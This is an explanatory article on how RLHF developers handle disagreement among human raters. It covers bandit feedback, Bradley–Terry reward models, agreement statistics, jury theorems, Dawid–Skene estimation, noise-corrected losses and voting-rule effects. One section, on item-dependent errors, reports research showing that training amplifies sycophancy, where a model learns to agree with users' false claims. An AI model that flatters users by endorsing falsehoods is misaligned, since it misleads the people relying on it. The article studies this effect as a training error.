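# Learning from noisy and subjective human feedback: rater disagreement, bandit feedback and majority votes

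## Human feedback data and what disagreement between raters can mean

AI developers train and test their models partly on human feedback, which is people's judgements of the models' output. A rater is anyone who gives such a judgement, whether as a paid worker or as a user of the product. Raters often disagree, and a developer who wants to turn their judgements into training data has to decide, usually with little evidence, what the disagreement means.

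A user might ask a chatbot how to tell their landlord that they are leaving before the lease ends. Reply A is a four-line email, ready to send. Reply B is longer. It warns that an early exit may cost the deposit, suggests a phone call first, and then offers a draft. Of five people who compare the replies, three prefer A and two prefer B. If the developer keeps only the majority label, "A is better", the record won't show that two people preferred B. Whether this loses useful information depends on why the five people disagreed.

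### The forms feedback takes

The five raters above produced a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with a label for the one a rater preferred. Interfaces for collecting pairs differ. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, Lambert compares a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale, used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, on which the rater has to favor one output. Most developers then discard how strong the preference was and keep only which output the rater preferred.

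A rater can also score one output alone, say from 1 to 5. Scores seem to carry more information than choices, but people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that one rater gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Their rankings were more alike when they compared pairs instead. A thumbs up or down costs less to collect and gives a single bit of information. Like a star rating, it is explicit feedback, because the user states a judgement. Clicks cost the least to collect and are implicit feedback, because the developer infers a judgement from the user's behaviour.

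Scores, thumbs and clicks usually give information only about the output that the user saw. This is called bandit feedback. The machine translation conference WMT (2017) ran a contest on learning from it and explained the name to entrants with the example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but never finds out what the others would have paid. A translation system pulls an arm when it proposes a translation. If the chatbot had shown the tenant only reply A and received a thumbs up, its developer would know that A was acceptable but nothing about B. A preference pair covers both replies, though it doesn't show whether either was any good.

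### From judgements to a trained model

The usual way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, and their recipe has three steps:

1. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the training set), and the model learns to imitate them.
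2. Raters rank between four and nine outputs for each of a larger set of prompts. The developers break each ranking into pairs and fit a reward model, which gives any output a score meant to predict how people would judge it.
3. The AI model answers further prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

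Ouyang and colleagues call the setting of step 3 a "bandit environment", where each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. RLHF therefore also uses bandit feedback, but the reward model supplies it.

The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

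Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. To fit the reward model, the developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ averaged over all pairs, where $w$ is the reply the rater preferred and $l$ is the other.

In the landlord example, training on all five votes gives a best-fitting gap of $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$, at which the formula gives A a 60% chance. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap gets. This item then does nothing to limit the gap, though other training pairs and a short training run normally will.

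In 2026, some rewards come from programs instead of human judgements. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths result or a software test, developers reward correctness directly. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can verify, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of over 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They also point out that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to judge outputs, even though those companies had access to the strongest models.

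AI judges, models that grade other models' outputs, now do much of this work, and their grades often depend at least indirectly on human votes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts choose between pairs of long research reports. They then trained a model to write a grading rubric for each query, rewarding it when the rubric ranked the experts' choice higher. An AI judge grades reports using these rubrics, and its grades are used to train the system that writes the reports. Disagreement among the experts therefore affects both the rubric-writing model and the report-writing system, including on queries that no expert has seen.

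Developers also use human labels to check AI judges, and the result can depend on whose labels they use. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ran three AI judges on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons. All three judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from people writing labels to people approving a machine's labels, and report that people tend to confirm a suggestion if it looks plausible. Agreement collected this way is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently.

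### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, which is the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer to the same item. Five raters make ten pairs. In the landlord example, three of those pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, so raw agreement is 40%.

Raw figures flatter, because two people who answer by tossing coins will agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. Krippendorff's alpha does so by comparing the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on items at random, $D_e$:

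$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two raters choose between A and B in the same 10 comparisons and agree on 7. They disagree on 3 of 10, so $D_o = 0.30$. Suppose also that 10 of their 20 labels are A and 10 are B. If we draw two labels at random without replacement, 10 of the 19 labels left after the first draw differ from the first, so $D_e = 10/19 \approx 0.526$. Then $\alpha = 1 - 0.30/0.526 \approx 0.43$, so 70% agreement here is less than halfway from chance ($\alpha = 0$) to perfect agreement ($\alpha = 1$).

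Cohen's kappa (for two raters) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) use the same idea but estimate chance agreement slightly differently. All of these measures can give odd results when nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use what they remember about a user, two raters checked 200 pairs of test items and agreed on 99.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.000. One rater must have given the same answer all 200 times and the other 199 times. Two people who hardly ever vary their answer will agree that often even without looking at the items, so the 99.5% doesn't measure whether they would spot the same exceptions.

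### Published agreement rates

People still quote the agreement rates from early RLHF projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other about as often (73%) on a subset they judged, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Most comparisons had a label from only one rater. Where enough raters had labeled the same comparisons, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

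InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the lowest well-known figure, about 63%, but this is agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowdworkers rather than among raters. That project left out comparisons in which the rater had chosen the weakest degree of preference, and weighted the rest equally. If the labels were evenly split, 72% raw agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected score of about 0.44, and 63% to about 0.26.

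Agreement on hard comparisons has not improved since then, although models have improved enormously. Lv and colleagues had three experts, each with at least a master's degree, judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa 0.428, and the experts were unanimous on only 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was low partly because the team kept only the two best reports for each query, which removed the easy comparisons. It also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, reports about 80% agreement between people who followed a rubric. That figure comes from a check on 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so it could easily be off by ten points.

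Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. This seems too pessimistic, because a good predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 60% of all people prefer reply A. Two people picked at random then agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), but a model that always picks A matches a random person 60% of the time, and matches the majority label even more often.

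Some published agreement figures are much higher, but they can reflect how the data was filtered. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using a weighting that penalises large disagreements far more than small ones. More importantly, they collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. If the landlord example received three votes for "A slightly better" and two for "B slightly better", this procedure would keep the three A votes and drop the two B votes, so a split decision would enter the dataset as a unanimous one.

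A disagreement rate can also overstate how much raters differ. Jha found that the two experts rating each MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, but they used a five-point scale, which allows more ways to disagree than a choice between two replies. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Those items are easier, so Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound on disagreement between the groups.

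### Three readings of a split vote

The oldest interpretation of a three-to-two vote is that there is one right answer and some raters got it wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave this view its standard statistical form. They studied patient records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown. Their method alternates between estimating the likely true answers, given how reliable each observer seems, and estimating each observer's reliability, given those answers. It needs overlapping judgements but no answer key. In the landlord example, it might well favour B if the two people who chose B had proved more reliable elsewhere than the three who chose A. It cannot allow for both groups being right, because it assumes one true answer per item.

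Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against that assumption in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had asked crowds of workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. When the sentence plainly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". When it mentioned that antibiotics were scarce and that DDT served to control the insects that spread typhus, the workers gave many different answers. Aroyo and Welty took this disagreement as a sign that the sentence expressed the relation less clearly. Experts disagreed too, with their medical experts agreeing on only 30% of sentences. More detailed instructions reduced disagreement but didn't improve quality, because they pushed people into choices they did not believe in. Aroyo and Welty still counted a worker who disagreed with nearly everyone on nearly everything as a poor worker.

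Their examples concern what a sentence means. Legitimate disagreement is easier to defend for chatbot replies, since a tenant in a hurry and a tenant worried about the deposit may want different things. In their position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) describe how language technology researchers first discarded such variation as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models. They argue that preserving it should become an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because a preference dataset is supposed to represent people's values, which differ. They use "error" only for answers given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse, and admit that errors remain hard to tell from legitimate variation in practice. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest following the courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish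 the dissent beside it. Munir and colleagues are harsher, calling it a fallacy to treat raters as noisy sensors. They add that badly paid workers may give the answer they think the client wants, so even agreement doesn't prove that raters share a view.

Both of these camps assume that the five raters had opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that bore little relation to each other. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response: genuine preferences, preferences that the rater forms on the spot, and measurement artefacts, such as when one rater takes "helpful"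 to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. They accept that raters probably do hold real preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they worry about value-laden or unfamiliar questions. There is some reason for this worry, since many ratings are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same reply in only 68.0% of them.

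A rater's wavering can be informative. Someone who picks A three times out of four may have a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues agree up to a point, but they object that the order of the replies on the screen could produce the same split. A model trained on those votes would then learn the order effect as if it were a value.

Each reading calls for a different treatment of the landlord item. If one camp is mistaken, the developer should find out which and keep one label. If the tenants want different things, the developer should keep the three-to-two share. If the raters had no view, the developer should drop the item or ask a better question. The vote is a poor guide to which reading is correct. If a right answer exists and each rater independently finds it 80% of the time, five raters will split three to two, in one direction or the other, on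 about 26% of items. The figure is 58% if 60% of people firmly prefer one reply, and 63% if everybody chooses at random. A close vote is therefore some evidence against there being a right answer that the raters reliably find, but it does little to distinguish a firm difference of taste from no opinion at all. Asking the same five people again a week later would distinguish these two cases better, because raters with firm tastes should repeat their votes and raters choosing at random probably would not.

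## Statistical theory: when a majority vote recovers the right label

Suppose the two replies to the tenant state different notice periods, and raters only have to say which is legally correct. One reply is right regardless of what raters think, so a split vote means at least one rater made a mistake. The case for majority votes is strongest here, and mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century.

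### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that larger juries are more likely to reach a correct majority if each juror finds the right answer with the same probability $p$, above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. Independence means that learning one juror was wrong doesn't make it more likely that another was. The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties.

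With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Three raters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority in 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4% of cases, and five give one in 83.7%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when raters do worse than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, three give a correct majority in only 35.2% of cases and five in 31.7%, so asking one person would be better.

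### Errors that raters share

Developers usually have raters work alone, but this doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still be wrong for the same reason. Raters read the same instructions, look at the same screen and may share a misconception about tenancy law.

Suppose that five items in six are straightforward, and each rater gets them right 80% of the time. Every sixth item contains a trap, such as an invented statute that sounds genuine, and each rater gets it right only 20% of the time. Each rater is still right on 70% of all items, but the majority gains much less from extra votes:

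| Raters | Right 70% of the time, independent errors | Right 70% of the time, shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 83.3% |

Adding raters cannot raise the last column above 83.3%, the share of items without a trap. On the trap items, more votes make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result for groups that face favourable circumstances more often than equally unfavourable ones. The share of cases in which a very large group is right is then the share in which circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

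Correlation also reduces how much each extra rater adds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one rater being right and another being right, the average of $n$ votes is only as precise as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In the example with traps, $\rho$ is about 0.24, so five raters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent raters, and a thousand to little more than four.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to raters' working conditions. Averaging removes most of the effect of stress if it pushes some judgements one way and some the other, but if it pushes most judgements the same way for months, the shift remains after averaging, even when one rater's stress is unrelated to another's. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis, but so far no data showing that stress shifts preferences.

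### Weighting raters by their reliability

Condorcet also assumed that all raters are equally good. When they aren't, a plain majority can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two crowdworkers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time. If errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the best rule gives each vote a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy. The expert's vote then weighs 2.20 and each crowdworker's 0.41, so the expert's answer wins even when both crowdworkers disagree.

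Developers rarely know these accuracies. The method of Dawid and Skene estimates them from the votes. In its full form, it describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each answer when A is right and when B is right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the guessed labels to estimate that rater's error rates.
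3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to recompute the probability of each label for each item, so that the votes of accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the three raters who chose reply A are each right 60% of the time, and the two who chose B are each right 85% of the time. The votes are then 9.5 times as likely if B is right as if A is right, so B has about a 90% probability of being right even though it lost the vote.

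The procedure looks circular, but votes do carry information about reliability, because accurate raters agree with each other more often than careless ones. In the simplest version, rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct. If raters $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of items, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies. Suppose the first and second agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% would produce these agreement rates, but so would accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40%. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that raters do better than chance on average.

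In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) proved that the error rate of a version of the Dawid–Skene method falls exponentially as raters are added, provided that there are enough items to learn each rater's accuracy. They also constructed a case in which most raters answer at random, so that majority voting fails to converge on the truth but the Dawid–Skene estimate still converges quickly. However, they found that majority voting is more robust when the assumed model of the raters is wrong. One obvious way for the model to be wrong is for raters to share errors, since raters who make the same mistakes will agree with each other and so look reliable.

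### Training on every vote

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out what a model loses by learning from majority labels instead of individual votes. In their basic setting, $m$ raters label each of $n$ items. All raters have the same probability of giving each answer, which is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the item's features. The Bradley–Terry model has this form when a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. They compared estimating the weights from all $nm$ votes with estimating them from the $n$ majority labels.

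Training on majority labels gives weights that point in the right direction but are too large. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, a majority of five chooses A 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. A model that fits the majority labels learns these higher figures. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores is 0.41 for single votes, 0.77 for majorities of five and 1.70 for majorities of 25. Cheng and colleagues prove that the inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ votes. More votes therefore make the model more overconfident about which answer the next rater will choose. The majority labels alone aren't enough to correct this, because a strong preference among a few raters and a weak preference among many can produce the same labels.

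Majority labels also make the estimated direction of the weights less precise. With $m$ raters per item, the estimate's asymptotic variance (its random error when the number of items is large) shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ when the model learns from every vote, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when it learns from majority labels. A developer who keeps only majority labels therefore needs about $\sqrt{m}$ times as many items for the same precision, up to a constant factor. With 25 raters, that is roughly five times as many.

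This happens because a majority label is informative only when the vote could have gone either way. When the number of raters $m$ is large, only items whose vote probability is within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of an even split meet that condition. On all other items the winner is almost certain in advance, and the useful information is the margin, which the developer has discarded. The loss is smaller when most items have close votes and larger when most are easy.

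The comparison reverses if the assumed model is wrong. Suppose the chance of choosing the better reply rises with its lead along a curve other than the logistic one. A model that fits every vote to the wrong curve then has an error that extra raters can't remove, so its variance stops falling as $m$ grows. With majority labels, the variance still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, because the winner depends mostly on which side of 50% the item lies. This is a serious argument for majority votes, since nobody knows the true curve for human raters. The argument is limited, though, because Cheng and colleagues assume that all raters follow the same underlying rule, so raters can differ in how reliably they apply it but not in what they favour.

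A developer can also try to get both advantages by estimating each rater's reliability and then using those estimates to train on all the votes. If the estimates converge to the true values, this method recovers the $1/m$ rate.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on image labels. For 108 photographs of two similar kinds of blue bird, with 39 labels each, a model trained on every vote made fewer errors and was better calibrated than one trained on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 pictures, the two methods hardly differed, because raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the pictures. Training on every vote did better when only the 441 pictures on which at most 90% of raters agreed were used. In a third test, with simulated raters, Dawid–Skene labels beat majority labels, and training on every vote beat both, though the test was favourable because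 the assumed model was the correct one.

### Random flips

Most preference pairs are rated by only one person, so there is no majority vote to take. A reward model can still average out some mistakes, because it fits its scores to thousands of pairs at once. Whether this works depends on which pairs the raters get wrong.

The simplest model of label noise is a random flip: with probability $\varepsilon$, the recorded label is the opposite of the one it should have been, whatever the replies contain. If the true chance of preferring A is $p$, the chance of seeing a label for A is

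$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A flip rate of 0.2 turns a true 80% preference for A over B into an observed 68%. The score gap shrinks from $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ to $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$, but A still scores higher. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the order of preferences stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

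Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward model ranks all replies correctly, ideal training on its scores improves the AI model, even when the gaps between the scores are wrong. The result need not be the best possible model. The experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) are consistent with this. Reward models identified the better answer on a standard test 80% of the time when a quarter of their training labels were random, 72% when three quarters were, and 53%, close to chance, when all were.

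Some one-sided errors are equally harmless. If a rater tends to pick the reply on the left but the developer places replies at random, the bias works against good and bad replies alike. Nishimori and colleagues show that errors which depend only on the label's position amount to random flips once the developer swaps the pairs at random. They extend this to a rater who always prefers one AI model's answers regardless of quality, which is less convincing because such a rater is wrong every time the other model does better, and their noise model assumes error rates below one half.

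### Flips that depend on the item

In practice, raters' mistakes probably cluster on certain items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical of preference data, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and calls learning from such data an open problem.

On an item where the flip rate is above one half, the recorded preference reverses. With a flip rate of 0.7, a true 80% preference for A becomes 38%, and collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong reply. Uneven flip rates can also reverse a ranking, even if they all stay below one half. Suppose that people prefer A to some third reply C 80% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time, so A deserves the higher score. If A is long and hard to judge, its comparisons might have a flip rate of 0.3, while B's have a rate of 0.05. In the data, A will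 then beat C 62% of the time and B will beat C 68% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons will rank B above A, and more data of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. They predict it from the replies' lengths, how unlikely the text is under the AI model, and the gap between the model's implicit scores, training the predictor together with the model. At an estimated flip rate of 0.5 the pair drops out of training, and above 0.5 the method can treat the recorded loser as the winner. The guarantee depends on accurate flip rates, which are hard to estimate from preference data alone. An observed 68% preference could be a true 80% with a flip rate of 0.2, a true 95% with a flip rate of 0.3, or a true 68% with no flips. The method relies on the chosen features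 to distinguish these cases, so if long replies divide people because tastes differ, it may record a real preference as an error.

Errors that favour one kind of reply are even worse, because training can magnify them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, including when the user is wrong. Ideal RLHF training multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here $r$ is the reply's score, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker.

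Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. If nothing else affects the scores, agreement scores 0.41 higher than correction. With $\beta = 5$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^{5 \times 0.41} \approx 7.6$, and the trained model agrees 88% of the time. Random label flips would have weakened the raters' preference, but here the preference itself is the error. Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps of this kind were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

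### A noise-corrected loss

When flips really are random and their rate is known, there is an exact correction. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the AI model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It works for reward models too. Let $\ell(w,l) = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ be the usual loss when the label names $w$ as the winner and $l$ as the loser. The corrected loss is

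$$\hat\ell(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts the loss for the opposite label, in proportion to the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.2, this gives $1.33\,\ell(w,l) - 0.33\,\ell(l,w)$. If 68% of the labels favour A, the average weight on "A wins" is $0.68 \times 1.33 - 0.32 \times 0.33 = 0.80$, which is the true preference. Label smoothing, an older heuristic, adds the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. With the same settings, it would lower the 68% to about 61%, further from the true 80%.

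The correction makes estimates noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs for the same guarantee. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

In their main test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after the researchers had flipped each label with probability 0.4. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94, still below the 0.99 reached with clean labels. The researchers had made the flips random and knew the rate, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

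Outside such a test, the developer must supply $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, but held-out labels from the same raters contain the same flips. A small set of trusted labels would work better, if the developer can get one.

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the problem by using a symmetric loss, meaning one whose values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. Random flips then leave the ranking of candidate reward models unchanged, so nobody has to know the flip rate. However, the scores no longer express how strong a preference is. For an isolated pair with an 80% preference, training with the sigmoid loss (one of the losses they consider) pushes the two scores apart without limit, just as training on a majority label does.

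### The assumption of a right answer

All these results assume that the question has a correct answer. *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" of such theorems. The assumption is safe for the legal notice period, but it may be false for the tone of an email, because there may be no fact that makes a judgement of taste correct. Often the problem is only that the question is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title gives the example of an election in which voters might be choosing the candidate who would best serve the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Which reply is better?" is ambiguous in much the same way, and clearer instructions can sometimes give it a right answer.

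A model that assumes a right answer can fit the data well even if no right answer exists. Suppose that the raters and researchers in the 2020 summarisation project each found the better summary 83% of the time, with independent errors. Single raters would then agree with the researchers 72% of the time and majorities of three 78% of the time, close to the actual 72% and 77%. But the predictions would be the same if neither summary were better and 83% of people preferred one of them.

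The Dawid–Skene method also cannot distinguish differences in taste from errors, so it will rate people with a consistent minority taste as unreliable. If the developer has other reasons to think that tastes differ, they need to choose a rule for combining them, and established voting rules such as the Borda count and the Copeland rule can pick different winners from the same votes.

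## Voting theory: what one reward model does with conflicting preferences

When raters disagree because they want different things, there is no correct answer for a vote to recover. A reward model still gives each reply only one score, so fitting the scores settles a conflict between users, much as an election does. The voting rule depends on how the developer prepares the labels.

In the earlier example of the tenant's question, reply A is the short email and reply B is an email with a warning about the deposit. A third reply, C, explains the risk to the deposit but contains no email. Suppose 60% of users want something to send and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 40% worry about the money and rank them B, C, A, with no mistakes in either group.

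| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The Borda count ranks a reply by its average share of wins against the others, so B wins. The Copeland rule counts the head-to-head contests that a reply wins by majority, so A wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with five people choosing between three colours, and calls the Borda result counterintuitive because most people's favourite colour loses. The Borda result can also be defended, because B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of users like A least.

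### Bradley–Terry fitting ranks replies by Borda count

If the developer pools everyone's labels and fits a Bradley–Terry model, the scores rank the replies in Borda order. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

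The proof is short. Suppose raters compare every pair of replies to a prompt equally often, and let $p_{xy}$ be the share of labels that favour $x$ over $y$. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{x \neq y} p_{xy} \log \sigma(r_x - r_y)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma(r_x - r_y) = \sum_{y \neq x} p_{xy}$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $x$ multiplied by the number of other replies. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each reply's average win rate exactly, even if they get individual pairs wrong. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides includes $x$ itself in the left-hand sum, which becomes $f(r_x)$, where $f(t) = \sum_y \sigma(t - r_y)$ is the same increasing function for every reply. A reply with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher $r$.

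In the example, the best fit gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24. The model then predicts that 42% of users prefer A to B, when 60% do. It offsets this error by predicting that 78% prefer A to C, when 60% do. B scores highest because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%, so including a reply that everyone ranks below B reverses the order of A and B.

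Training can turn this small lead into a large one. Suppose the original AI model writes the three replies equally often, and training multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{5r}$, as in the earlier example of sycophancy. The trained model writes B 82% of the time. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, it would write only B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls this way of choosing a reply the maximal Borda rule.

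The proof assumes that every reply can have any score, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the equivalence with Borda depends on this assumption. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. In an extreme case where the score could depend only on length and users usually favoured longer replies, the model would score a long reply above a short one even where everybody prefers the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that constructs such failures for linear reward models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and they report that later work extended it to richer models. Borda never ranks a reply above one that everybody prefers to it. How often large reward models do so is an empirical question.

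### Majority labels turn the rule into Copeland

Suppose several raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the majority label before fitting. Every $p_{xy}$ becomes 1 or 0. A reply's average win rate is then the share of majority contests it wins, which is its Copeland score. In the example, A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. The proof above still applies, but the scores may grow without limit unless the developer adds a small penalty on large ones. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves this result and recommends the procedure, because the reward model gives the highest score to any reply that beats every other by majority.

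Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take majority votes this way and treat the discarded votes as noise. The developers may have meant only to clean their data, but they also changed whose preferences win.

With few raters per pair, the result can fall between the two rules. Imagine many prompts that divide users in the same 60/40 way, with a fresh group of raters for each pair. As the previous section showed, majority labels exaggerate a 60% preference, and more so with more raters. Here this raises A's win rate against both B and C. Averaged over the prompts, the results are:

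| Raters per pair | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | B |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.676 | B |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.659 | A |

Here, going from three raters to five changes which reply the model learns to write, though it looks like a decision about budget and accuracy.

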